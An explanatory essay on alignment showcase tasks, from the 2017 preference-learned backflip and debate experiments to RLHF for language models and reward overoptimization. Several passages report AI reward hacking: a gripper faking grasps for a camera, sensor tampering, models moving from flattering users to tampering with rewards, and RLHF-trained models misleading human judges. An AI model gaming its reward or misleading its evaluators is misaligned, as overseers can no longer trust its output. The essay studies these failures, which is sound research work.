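# How small showcase tasks shaped confidence in alignment techniques

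## What is a showcase task, and why does alignment research use them?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. In this field, a showcase task is a small, easily shown task that researchers use to demonstrate a method, and by which the method becomes known. Two well-known examples came from OpenAI, the first jointly with DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by asking a person, hundreds of times, which of two short video clips looked better. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had two programs argue over which handwritten digit a picture showed, while a third program judged the debate and could see only a few of the picture's pixels.

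The researchers cared about two procedures, learning a goal from human choices and settling a question by argument, more than the tasks used to demonstrate them. Nobody needed a robot to somersault, and computers could already read handwritten digits. The researchers hoped both procedures would one day work on tasks where people can't write down what a good result is, or can't recognise one without help.

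### Rewards, and what goes wrong with them

An alignment technique is a procedure for making a system behave as people want. The simplest is imitation. For example, a person steers a robotic gripper to pick up a block, and the system learns to copy the movement. Imitation stops working when the person cannot do the task. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's, which nobody can steer well enough to demonstrate a task.

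In reinforcement learning, the system finds the behaviour by trial and error, so it needs no example to copy. At each step the agent (the program that acts) receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. In the Atari game Pong, the observations are screen images, the actions are movements of the paddle and the reward comes from the points. Movements that tend to lead to points become more frequent, without anyone explaining to the agent how to return a ball.

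The rule that produces the number is the reward function. Games come with one, the score. For most other tasks somebody has to write it, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the backflip, includes a hand-written specimen. With its variables renamed, it reads:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

The spin term multiplies everything else, so the robot gets no reward for height unless it is also rotating. The formula has no term for the backflip itself or for landing upright. It combines quantities that tend to produce a flip when they all increase together. Writing such a function was feasible for a jump, but Christiano and colleagues ask the reader to try writing one for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. That function would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and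 it is far from clear which readings mean a well-scrambled egg.

A formula that only roughly matches the goal can lead to reward hacking, in which the system raises its measured reward without achieving the intended goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes. The robot might switch off its own vision so that it finds no messes, cover them with something it can't see through, or hide from people so that they can't point out new ones.

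OpenAI's researchers met a real case in 2017 while training a robot to grasp objects. The reward was based on feedback from a person watching through a camera instead of a written formula, and the robot learned to exploit the limits of what that person could see. It placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

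Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising a system when supervision cannot keep up with it. Amodei and colleagues originally defined it in terms of the human effort required. In their example, a cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. Office workers could settle each case by saying whether they have lost anything, but they cannot be asked about every object on the floor. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a 2021 guide, distinguishes the problem of saving human effort from a harder one, in which a system has become so capable that people can no longer tell whether it is acting in their interest or deceiving them.

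Computer code illustrates the difference. If a superhuman AI wrote a subtly malicious program, a reviewer with unlimited time might still miss the flaw. The example comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), a critical study of AI safety benchmarks, which lists it among "dubious" intuitive arguments for working on scalable oversight. The paper also gives an equally dubious argument against such work, which is that the term covers any effort to get very capable systems to do what people want, and so amounts to ordinary capabilities research. Debate, the method behind the digit game, is meant for the harder problem, where extra time may not be enough for a reviewer to find the flaw.

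### Testing a method before its intended use exists

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a human supervisor can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They cannot perform others but can recognize success, as with the paper's example of a backflip. In a third group of tasks, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right, because the explanation is too hard to follow or the flaw is too subtle to notice.

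A method for that last group should be tested on a system that is better than its supervisor at the task. This was hard to arrange in 2018 because, as Irving and colleagues note, existing systems were mostly weaker than humans. They instead gave the debaters information that the judge could not see and limited how much of it the debaters could pass on, replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". This information asymmetry has been a standard stand-in for superior ability ever since. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives two further reasons for choosing a modest task. Language models of the time could not yet argue well enough in words, and a test is easier to run on a task that humans can do, since someone has to know the right answer to say which side deserved to win.

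Preference learning, the method behind the backflip, had a milder version of the same problem. Christiano and colleagues describe two ways to evaluate it. If a task already has a reward function, researchers can hide it from the agent, train the agent only on human comparisons, and then check the true score. If a task has no reward function, they can only describe a goal in ordinary language and judge whether the agent's behavior matches what they had in mind. They add that the second case is where the method would be useful in practice. Researchers can therefore measure the method most precisely on tasks that don't need it, and have to rely on their own impressions for tasks that do, such as the backflip.

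The computer scientist Allen Newell had a term for part of this in *On the Function, Design, Execution, and Care of Demos* (1975), a memo on showing research systems to visitors. Among several sorts of fakery, the memo lists the "support fake", in which researchers fake some of the surroundings so that the object of interest can run. Newell did not condemn this, but he proposed that a demo should announce all fakery clearly, as Irving and colleagues do.

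It is unclear whether a judge who lacks facts is a good model of a judge who lacks ability. Showing the first kind of judge the missing fact solves the problem. But Irving and colleagues also imagine a judge facing a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters can point to the exact line in dispute, and the judge may still not understand its terms.

### Four jobs for a small task

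A small task can at least show that a method works at all. One success is enough for this, and it is fair to choose a favourable task because the claim is only that a working case exists. In 2017, it was unclear whether preference learning could work in practice. Agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to score all of it would have been too expensive. Christiano and colleagues had to cut the human labour by several orders of magnitude to make the idea practical, and they showed they had done so with an agent that learned from a modest number of comparisons. OpenAI likewise described the digit debates as "proof-of-concept" experiments and "quite preliminary".

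Small tasks also let researchers isolate a mechanism by changing one part at a time. Christiano and colleagues did this by removing individual components of their method. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical volleys. This is good evidence about the effect of feedback timing, which would have been much harder to identify in a large system.

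A more recent case is *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026). MONA is a method that limits how far ahead an agent plans, so that the agent has less to gain from multi-step reward hacking. Camera Dropbox is a small environment that models tampering with a sensor. The paper uses it to study "in miniature" how the quality of oversight affects safety. It also points to earlier experiments in which language models went from flattering their users to tampering with their own reward. A small task needs some link like this to the full-sized problem for its results to apply beyond the task itself.

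Comparing methods is more demanding, because both methods have to attempt the same task and the choice of task should not decide the winner in advance. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reused the robot from the original backflip task, this time to train a double backflip. Its method succeeded with 300 human comparisons, while an agent whose reward model considered only the present moment failed to learn the trick. According to the paper, a model has to keep track of how many rotations have already happened in order to reward a double flip. The comparison therefore shows the value of memory on a task that requires it, but does not rank the two designs for tasks in general.

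Finally, researchers can use a small task to advertise an idea. OpenAI's post on the backflip opens with an animation of the jumping robot and ends with an invitation for readers who like such problems to join the company's safety team. This is reasonable, because a young field needs recruits and an animation explains learning from comparisons faster than an equation does.

The backflip has done at least three of these jobs. Newell's memo gives five functions of a demo: to back up a claim, to explain how a system works, to "strut" (to convey the quality and style of the group's research), to entertain and to educate. One demo often serves several. He observes that strutting is rarely the stated purpose, but it is nearly always in the background and is a main part of what visitors take away. Most visitors also don't know the field in detail, so they can't tell whether they should be impressed.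 Newell's remedy was calibration, in which the demonstrator shows the previous state of the art so that visitors can see the size of the advance.

Without this distinction, a viewer can easily think a task has shown more than it has. Someone who watches the robot land has good grounds to believe that the method can work. The video doesn't show whether another method would have worked as well, or whether the robot could manage a different task, such as handling eggs. Specialists can miss the distinction too. According to an article in Europhysics News (2023), physicists often conflate experiments that discover something with experiments that demonstrate it, and knowing the difference may change little in how they work. The difference matters more to an outsider who has to decide how far to trust the result.

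### Experiments and displays

The sociologist Harry Collins drew a sharper distinction between experiments and displays in a 1988 article on public experiments. The outcome of an experiment is in doubt, whereas organisers stage a display to succeed, usually after they have convinced themselves in private that it will. Both can involve the same equipment and measurements, and an audience may be unable to tell which it is watching.

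The standard illustration is a train crash. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel flasks, and the public was uneasy about it. On 17 July 1984, in front of television cameras, the board drove an unmanned train with a 140-ton diesel locomotive into one of these 50-ton flasks at 100 miles an hour. The flask lost only 0.29 psi of its 100 psi of internal pressure, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020). The board's chairman, Walter Marshall, told the cameras that anyone still unconvinced was not going to be convinced by anything. Collins and Pinch (2002) begin their account of the event in *Crash!* with this remark. The board wanted the public to see the collision, but engineers learned little from it that more conventional tests could not have taught them, as IFLScience points out.

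The flask did survive, but even when a display is truthful, it can be hard to tell how much to conclude from it. In *The Golem at Large*, which contains the crash chapter, Collins and Pinch write that the safety lessons people drew from the test were less clear than they appeared. They also argue that the same result can look positive or negative depending on the question it is supposed to answer. Their example is the Patriot, the American missile fired at incoming Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Early reports credited it with complete success, but by April 1992 government investigators could be fully confident of only one Scud destroyed in Saudi Arabia and perhaps one in Israel. Yet the Patriot may have helped keep Israel out of the war, as Washington wanted, whether or not it hit anything.

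A single alignment paper can contain both experiments and displays, in Collins's sense. The 2017 preference-learning paper includes tests whose outcomes were clearly not known in advance, since some went badly. On the Atari game Qbert, for example, the agent that learned from human comparisons never got past the first level. The backflip may well have been an experiment when someone first tried it, but it was a display by the time the public saw the video, because a failed attempt is unlikely to have led the announcement. How much selecting successes in this way weakens the evidence depends on what the demonstration is supposed to prove.

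To judge a showcase task, it helps to know what the researchers measured, what baseline they compared it with, and which features of the real problem were missing. In the train crash, the engineers measured the loss of pressure after a single collision. They did not crash a weaker container for comparison, which would have shown how severe the blow was, and a head-on crash is only one of the many accidents a flask could have on a railway. With alignment methods, the missing features tend to matter most, because the one most likely to be absent is the problem the method is meant to solve, a system whose work its supervisor cannot check. The person comparing clips of the robot could see whether it had landed upright, and anyone allowed to look at the whole picture could have read the digit.

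## What did the simulated backflip show about learning from preferences?

Christiano and colleagues trained two neural networks at the same time: a policy that chose the robot's movements and a reward model that predicted which behaviour a person would prefer. The reward model's output replaced a written reward function. The person's feedback trained only the reward model, which then scored everything the policy did. In the Atari games, it scored 50 million steps per agent, far more than anyone could have watched.

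### From a choice between clips to a reward

The procedure was a loop that began with an untrained policy moving the robot at random. The software cut clips of one to two seconds from the recording. A person watched two clips side by side and picked the better one, declared a tie or answered "can't tell". The software counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded "can't tell" answers.

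These choices then had to become numbers. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a reward, and the researchers added these up to get a total for the clip. To convert two totals into a prediction of the person's choice, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons:

probability that the person prefers A = e^(total for A) / (e^(total for A) + e^(total for B))

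Suppose each clip has only three moments (real clips of the robots had 15 to 60). The reward model scores the moments of clip A at 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, which total 2, and those of clip B at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which total 1. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹), where e is about 2.718. This comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%.

Training then minimises a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the model's predicted probability for the person's choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and little changes. If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and training lowers the rewards for moments like those in A and raises them for moments like those in B. If A's total fell to 1.6 and B's rose to 1.4, for example, the predicted chance of B would rise from 27% to 45%.

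Only the difference between the totals matters, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 73% in the example to 71%.

A single choice doesn't reveal which moment of the clip the person liked. The reward model has to learn that from many comparisons in which similar moments appear in different clips. The formula also gives every moment equal weight. *Preference Transformer* later criticised this assumption, because people are especially sensitive to striking moments and what they see early in a clip can affect how they judge the rest.

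The policy learned from the reward model's output by ordinary reinforcement learning, and its new behaviour supplied new clips. To choose which clips a person would compare, the researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the existing comparisons. The software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed the person those on which the three models disagreed most.

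### Tasks with a score to check against

Most of the paper's evidence comes from tasks whose built-in reward was hidden from the agent. The researchers also kept the agent from learning the goal in other ways. Some of the simulated robot tasks normally end when the robot falls over, which hints that falling is bad, so the researchers removed those endings. Christiano and colleagues explain in their appendix that they also blacked out the score on the Atari screens.

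The robots' original rewards included a penalty for large torques (turning forces at the joints). The researchers dropped it because a person watching a video can't see torque. That was reasonable, but it made the tests easier by removing a part of the goal that the method could not have learned from video.

On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making the one-legged Hopper move forward or balancing a pendulum, 700 human comparisons between clips per task produced agents that nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. The researchers also replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Human choices were usually between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's. On one task, with a walking robot called Ant, human choices worked better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood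 upright.

Most of these tests used contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and followed written rules. For Hopper, the first priority was moving the robot's centre to the right, and height broke ties. The built-in rewards were simple functions of distances, positions and velocities, so the contractors were estimating by eye something close to what the program calculated. This is good evidence that the method can recover a simple goal from human judgements.

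The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. Agents trained on the program's choices matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. Agents trained on human choices generally did about as well as those trained on the program's, or slightly worse. The exception was Enduro, a driving game in which an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car. The contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the resulting agent beat the one trained on the game's own score with the same learning algorithm.

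The most informative failure was Qbert, where the human-taught agent never finished the first level. When the program chose between clips instead of a person, the agent eventually played nearly as well as one trained on the real score. The learning procedure could therefore handle the game, and the problem was probably the human judgements. The researchers suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate.

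DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reported that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. The OpenAI post reported "strong and sometimes superhuman performance" in many of the environments and did not mention Qbert. The two organisations kept working on Atari. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues combined preference comparisons with expert demonstrations on nine games.

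Each of the human results comes from a single training run, while the curves for the program's choices and for ordinary reinforcement learning average three or five runs, so luck could have affected the human result on any one game. The evidence that the method is affordable is stronger. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

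"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested the method with parts removed one at a time, using a program instead of people to make the comparisons. Reaching the same result took many more comparisons with single frames than with clips. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from numerical scores. Choosing the pairs on which the reward models disagreed sometimes did worse than choosing pairs at random.

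The most striking result was a Pong agent that played endless volleys when it received all its feedback at the start of training. Its reward model had learned only from clips of early, clumsy play. As the agent changed, it reached situations that no comparison had covered, where the model could predict too high a reward, and it learned to seek out those situations. Leike and colleagues called this reward hacking. Asking for comparisons throughout training helps because the evaluator can see odd behaviour as it develops and mark it down.

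A program supplied the choices in these tests, so the results may not carry over exactly to people. *Preference Transformer* found that reward models of the 2017 type did better on some easy tasks when a script chose between clips than when people did, and that the script and the people often disagreed about which clip was better.

### The backflip itself

The backflip used the same settings as the tests on robots, but the evidence for it is different because Hopper had no built-in reward for flipping, and so no score to check. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, answering 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Each clip lasted a second and a half, so the 900 pairs showed 45 minutes of footage, or about 1% of what the robot did.

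Christiano and colleagues report that the robot learned to flip consistently, land upright and repeat. They back this with a video and four still frames. They don't give a success rate, the number of training runs or a rating by anyone outside the team.

The flips almost certainly came from the comparisons, since Hopper's usual reward is for moving forward and a robot moving at random does not land one backflip after another. But one video can't show how reliably the method works, or whether someone else could have taught the robot to backflip.

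Both organisations nevertheless associated the flip with inexperienced teachers. Leike and colleagues wrote that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was sometimes enough to teach an agent "entirely new complex behaviours", and gave backflips as their example. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Christiano and colleagues list the backflip among the behaviours that a non-expert can teach through feedback, although they state in the results section that they gave the feedback themselves. An author knows how the reward model learns, and might favour a promising half-turn early on because it could lead to a full one. The contractors succeeded with the other robot tasks, so they could plausibly have taught the flip too, but Christiano and colleagues didn't test this.

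The paper also demonstrated two other new behaviours. A robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300, although changes in the background disrupted this. OpenAI led with the backflip, which its post described as "simple to judge but challenging to specify", probably because viewers can check the result without knowing anything about machine learning, unlike a graph of rewards.

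The backflip was well suited to the method for the same reasons it was good to watch. An evaluator can tell from a second or two of video whether the robot is turning backwards, whereas Qbert clips of the same length confused people. The backflip shows what preference learning can do when people judge quickly and are nearly always right, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks where people misjudge what they see.

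### An hour of choices against two hours of code

OpenAI's researchers did specify a backflip by hand, which somewhat qualifies the claim that one is hard to specify. In a footnote to the post, they reported spending two hours on the hand-written reward, which was built around backward spin. A robot trained on it also learned to backflip, though the researchers found the result "a lot less elegant" than the one taught by comparisons. The preprint described it as unclear how to engineer a reward for such behaviours by hand. The conference version dropped that remark and called the behaviours "hard-to-specify" instead.

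By OpenAI's figures, preference learning took less than half the human time and produced a better-looking flip. But the comparison covers only one attempt at each method, and the people who judged the elegance had helped develop the preference method. The time also excludes the work of building the feedback system. A formula can be reused without more human work, while a new set of preferences takes another hour of watching. Preference learning did have the advantage that the evaluator didn't have to know which of the robot's sensor readings measured spin, and the same system could learn to run on one leg without a new formula.

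Reusing the formula gave other researchers a way to put a number on the flip. Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, compared three Hopper agents, with these results over eight seconds:

| How the agent learned | Human judgements | Score on OpenAI's formula | Backflips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the formula | none | 19,860 | 2 |
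| From comparisons, as in the 2017 paper | 350 | 2,064 | 1 |
| From ratings of its similarity to a video | 350 | 3,365 | 2 |

The third method was their own, and they gave the 2017 method well under half of its original 900 comparisons, so this is not a fair test of how well the 2017 method can do. The formula also favours the agent trained on it. The more telling result is that two agents did the same number of flips, even though one scored nearly six times as high. Most of the formula-trained agent's extra reward must have come from something other than additional flips, perhaps faster rotation or greater height, so a formula can be good enough to train a backflip and still measure backflips poorly.

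Writing such formulas has become easier since 2017. *Text2Reward* (2023) includes a reward function for Hopper's backflip that a language model wrote without being shown an example. The code rewards the foot joint for rotating quickly but ignores the direction, so it doesn't distinguish a backflip from a front flip. Someone would still have to watch the robot to see which one it had learned.

### What the camera could not show

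The robot hand that only appeared to grasp objects comes from the same OpenAI post as the backflip. OpenAI acknowledges there that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of "what behaviors look correct".

The evaluator saw the gripper's behaviour and approved of it, so further comparisons from the same camera would have strengthened the error. Even a reward model that predicted the evaluator's choices perfectly would have rewarded the trick. The Pong agent, by contrast, went wrong where nobody had compared any clips, and further comparisons could correct it.

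The backflip could hardly have failed in this way. Hopper is a two-dimensional robot, so a view from the side shows its whole posture. A gripper moves in three dimensions, and a single camera gives little sense of depth. OpenAI presented the added white lines as a remedy for "this particular problem" but gave no figures on how often the trick had occurred or how well the lines worked.

The remedy also depended on somebody noticing that the hand was empty and understanding why the evaluators had missed it. Researchers can do this when they can inspect the scene themselves. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, where this is much harder because a model can give a long technical answer that nobody on the team can easily tell is wrong.

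### Attempts to repeat the work

OpenAI made the work easier to repeat by releasing code for it. *Gathering human feedback* (2017) announced *rl-teacher*, a package with a reward predictor, an example agent and a web page for comparing clips. The package's documentation shows a backflipping Hopper and a two-legged robot doing ballet. It clearly states that "All videos are cherry-picked", so the videos can't show how often training succeeded.

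Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the system from the paper as a side project and described the experience in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). He expected it to take three months, but it took eight and cost about $850 in computing.

Rahtz's published code trained three agents. One learned to move a dot to the centre of a square and another learned to play Pong, both from choices made by a program. The third learned from Rahtz's own choices to stay alongside other cars in Enduro, which he had shortened so that changing weather would not confuse the reward model. He did not attempt the robot tasks, so his work confirms the general method but not the backflip.

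Some parts of the original design were unnecessary for these milestones. Rahtz used one reward model instead of three and picked clips at random, which seemed to work better in his early experiments. He also asked for comparisons at a constant rate, whereas the original design gradually reduced the rate.

Rahtz's training failed for a couple of months because he had not put the reward model's input on a standard scale. The reward model's accuracy did not reveal the problem, since the model predicted choices well even while the agent learned nothing useful. He later found that settings he had trusted for the moving dot worked in only one run out of three. Such instability was common in reinforcement learning at the time and is a good reason to want more than one run of the backflip.

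Rahtz was also unsure what the reward model had learned. In Enduro, he compared clips that covered nearly every position a car could have on the track. The model might have learned a general idea of staying level with other cars, or it might have memorised which positions he liked. It's hard to tell which from success on a small task, because a few hundred comparisons may be enough to cover most of what can happen. A few hundred would not cover a larger task, and a reward model that had only memorised examples would fail there.

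Other groups returned to the backflip. Gandhi and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County and the US Army Research Laboratory, got one flip from the 2017 method with 350 comparisons, which independently confirms that it can work. *Preference Transformer* reports a triple backflip as well as the double one, using a different reward model. Its feedback also came from the researchers themselves, who argued that control tasks need judgements from people who know the field and that crowd workers' answers can be noisy.

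The closest example of outsiders teaching a backflip is a tutorial from Toloka, a company that sells crowd work. *Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* explains how to have paid workers teach Hopper to flip. Workers first answer practice questions, and the system automatically bans those who often disagree with the majority. The tutorial sets the system to collect 9,000 comparisons, ten times as many as in 2017, and recommends having three to five people answer each one. It ends with the result of a single run, without measurements.

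## Did preference learning carry over to language models?

Two years after the backflip, OpenAI researchers applied preference learning to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019). They started with GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word of web pages. Labellers read an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and picked the most cheerful one or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model wrote text that labellers preferred to the original GPT-2's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

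The researchers trained another copy of GPT-2 to write cheerful text, scoring it with an existing program that recognised positive product reviews. Labellers preferred the version trained on human choices 77% of the time.

### What changed from the robot version

The basic loop stayed the same, and most of the changes arose because GPT-2 could already write. Hopper started from random movements, whereas GPT-2 only had to produce more of one kind of text it was already capable of writing. The researchers also built the reward model from a copy of GPT-2, because judging text requires some grasp of language. The reward model gave each complete passage a single score instead of scoring every moment.

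Starting from a competent model created a new risk, which was that training would damage what the model could already do. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original:

training reward = reward model's score − β × log(probability of the text under the trained model / its probability under the original model)

The researchers choose β, which sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If β is 0.1 and the trained model is ten times as likely as the original to write a certain summary, the penalty is 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23. The penalty keeps the text readable and close to the kind that people have compared, where the reward model is most reliable. Without it, a model rewarded for cheerfulness wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Training the backflip had needed no such penalty, since it started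 from random movements that were not worth preserving.

One accident showed how much the model's behaviour depended on the reward and the penalty. A change to the code accidentally reversed the signs of both, so the model still wrote fluent English but was now trained to produce whatever labellers would rate lowest. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

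### Summarisers that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues also tried summarization, which was a harder test. They collected 60,000 choices from labellers for each of two sources, news articles and Reddit posts, and kept collecting them as the model changed. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news.

These scores were suspiciously high. When the researchers looked at the summaries, they found the model was mostly copying. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, while skipping greetings and other preamble. Labellers slightly preferred the summaries produced by an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences.

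Copying did improve accuracy. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only claims that the original text supported. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so on one interpretation copying was a legitimate way to satisfy them.

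That does not explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to good summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that some labellers were mainly checking for copying, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. Two of the researchers agreed on the best of four samples about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed less than half the time. The labellers' approval did not match what the researchers wanted, as had happened with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp objects. Drawing lines on the picture had fixed the robot problem, but that kind of visual aid could not fix this one.

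### Better labels, then a general assistant

OpenAI put much more work into the labelling in its next attempt. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. The researchers also switched from updating the reward model continuously to retraining it between large batches of comparisons, which made poor labelling easier to catch. When choosing between two summaries, labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another.

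Researchers used 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Some of the improvement came from the models trained on comparisons writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. That version also summarised news articles well without having trained on any.

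The imitation baseline was weaker than it could have been because it learned from summaries that Reddit users had attached to their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to commission as many high-quality examples, so their result does not show whether spending the same money on good demonstrations would have worked as well.

In 2022 OpenAI extended preference learning from one task to almost anything a customer might ask for. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on requests sent in by customers and others made up by labellers. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some of the roughly 13,000 requests used in the first stage, in which GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of a further set of requests, and the researchers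 trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. They called the result InstructGPT.

Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. This comparison made the work famous, but it somewhat overstates the benefit of preference learning, because the original GPT-3 had no training in following instructions. A fairer baseline is the 175-billion-parameter model after the imitation stage alone. Raters preferred InstructGPT to this baseline about 73% of the time, a substantial gain that is mostly due to preference learning.

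InstructGPT also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text (21% against 41%). It followed some instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, although both were rare in its training. Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to a GPT-3 a hundred times larger. But it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

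### Were the labels still cheap, and the reward still learnable?

Preference learning needed far more human labelling for language models than for the backflip, which took less than an hour of someone's time. The summaries of 2020 took thousands of hours. Ranking helped, since putting nine answers in order yields 36 comparisons from one reading of the request. Preference learning still required little computing compared with building the model. By the figures of Ouyang and colleagues, the final stage used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3.

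Reward models could also still learn what people preferred, at least to the extent that people agreed. People had little to disagree about with the backflip, but InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. In a test that split these labellers into groups, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers whose data they were trained on and 70% of those made by a new group. They could hardly have done better, given how often the labellers disagreed.

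A reward model that predicts people's choices well can still fail as a training target. Stiennon and colleagues trained several models against the same reward model, with progressively weaker drift penalties, and asked people to judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher scores from the reward model went with worse summaries.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgements than they could buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one, treating its scores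 as the truth.

For reinforcement learning, the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the original. The divergence is the average of the drift penalty's log ratio over texts the trained model writes. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how fast they shrink as d grows (this β is unrelated to the one in the penalty). With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, the true score is 1 when d is 1 and peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7. It is below 1 again by the time d reaches 5, and when d is about 7.4 the model is no better than when it started. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so someone watching only that score would not see the decline.

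Larger reward models and more comparisons both slowed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance, although 900 had been enough to teach a robot to flip. The drift penalty protected less than it seems to, because in these experiments it had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

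The problem also persisted in methods without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation, a later method, the language model learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that nearly the same curve fits methods of this kind, using GPT-4's judgments as the true score. The fit was closer than the researchers had expected.

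Gao's curve describes the kind of error the Pong agent made, in which the reward model fails to match the judge. In the experiments, the judge was right by definition. Gao and colleagues say they left out cases where labellers choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and they cite the 2017 robot hand as the example in a footnote.

### When the judge cannot tell at a glance

Some language model outputs are easy to judge, as the backflip was. A reader can quickly tell whether a paragraph is cheerful or whether an answer fails to address the question. It is much harder to tell whether a long argument misrepresents a source or whether a program fails on unusual inputs. OpenAI partly avoided this difficulty when training InstructGPT by generally telling labellers to skip items that needed expertise they lacked.

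In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge language models' answers in limited time, using tasks with known answers. In the first task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, with help from an argument written by a language model. In the second, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test inputs. Neither group knew whether an answer came from a model before or after preference-style training.

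Training raised the rate at which people approved the answers by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the answers were hardly more often correct. The researchers also looked at questions that both versions of the model had got wrong, and measured how often people accepted the wrong answer:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model based on human verdicts about such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
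| Reading, reward model based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

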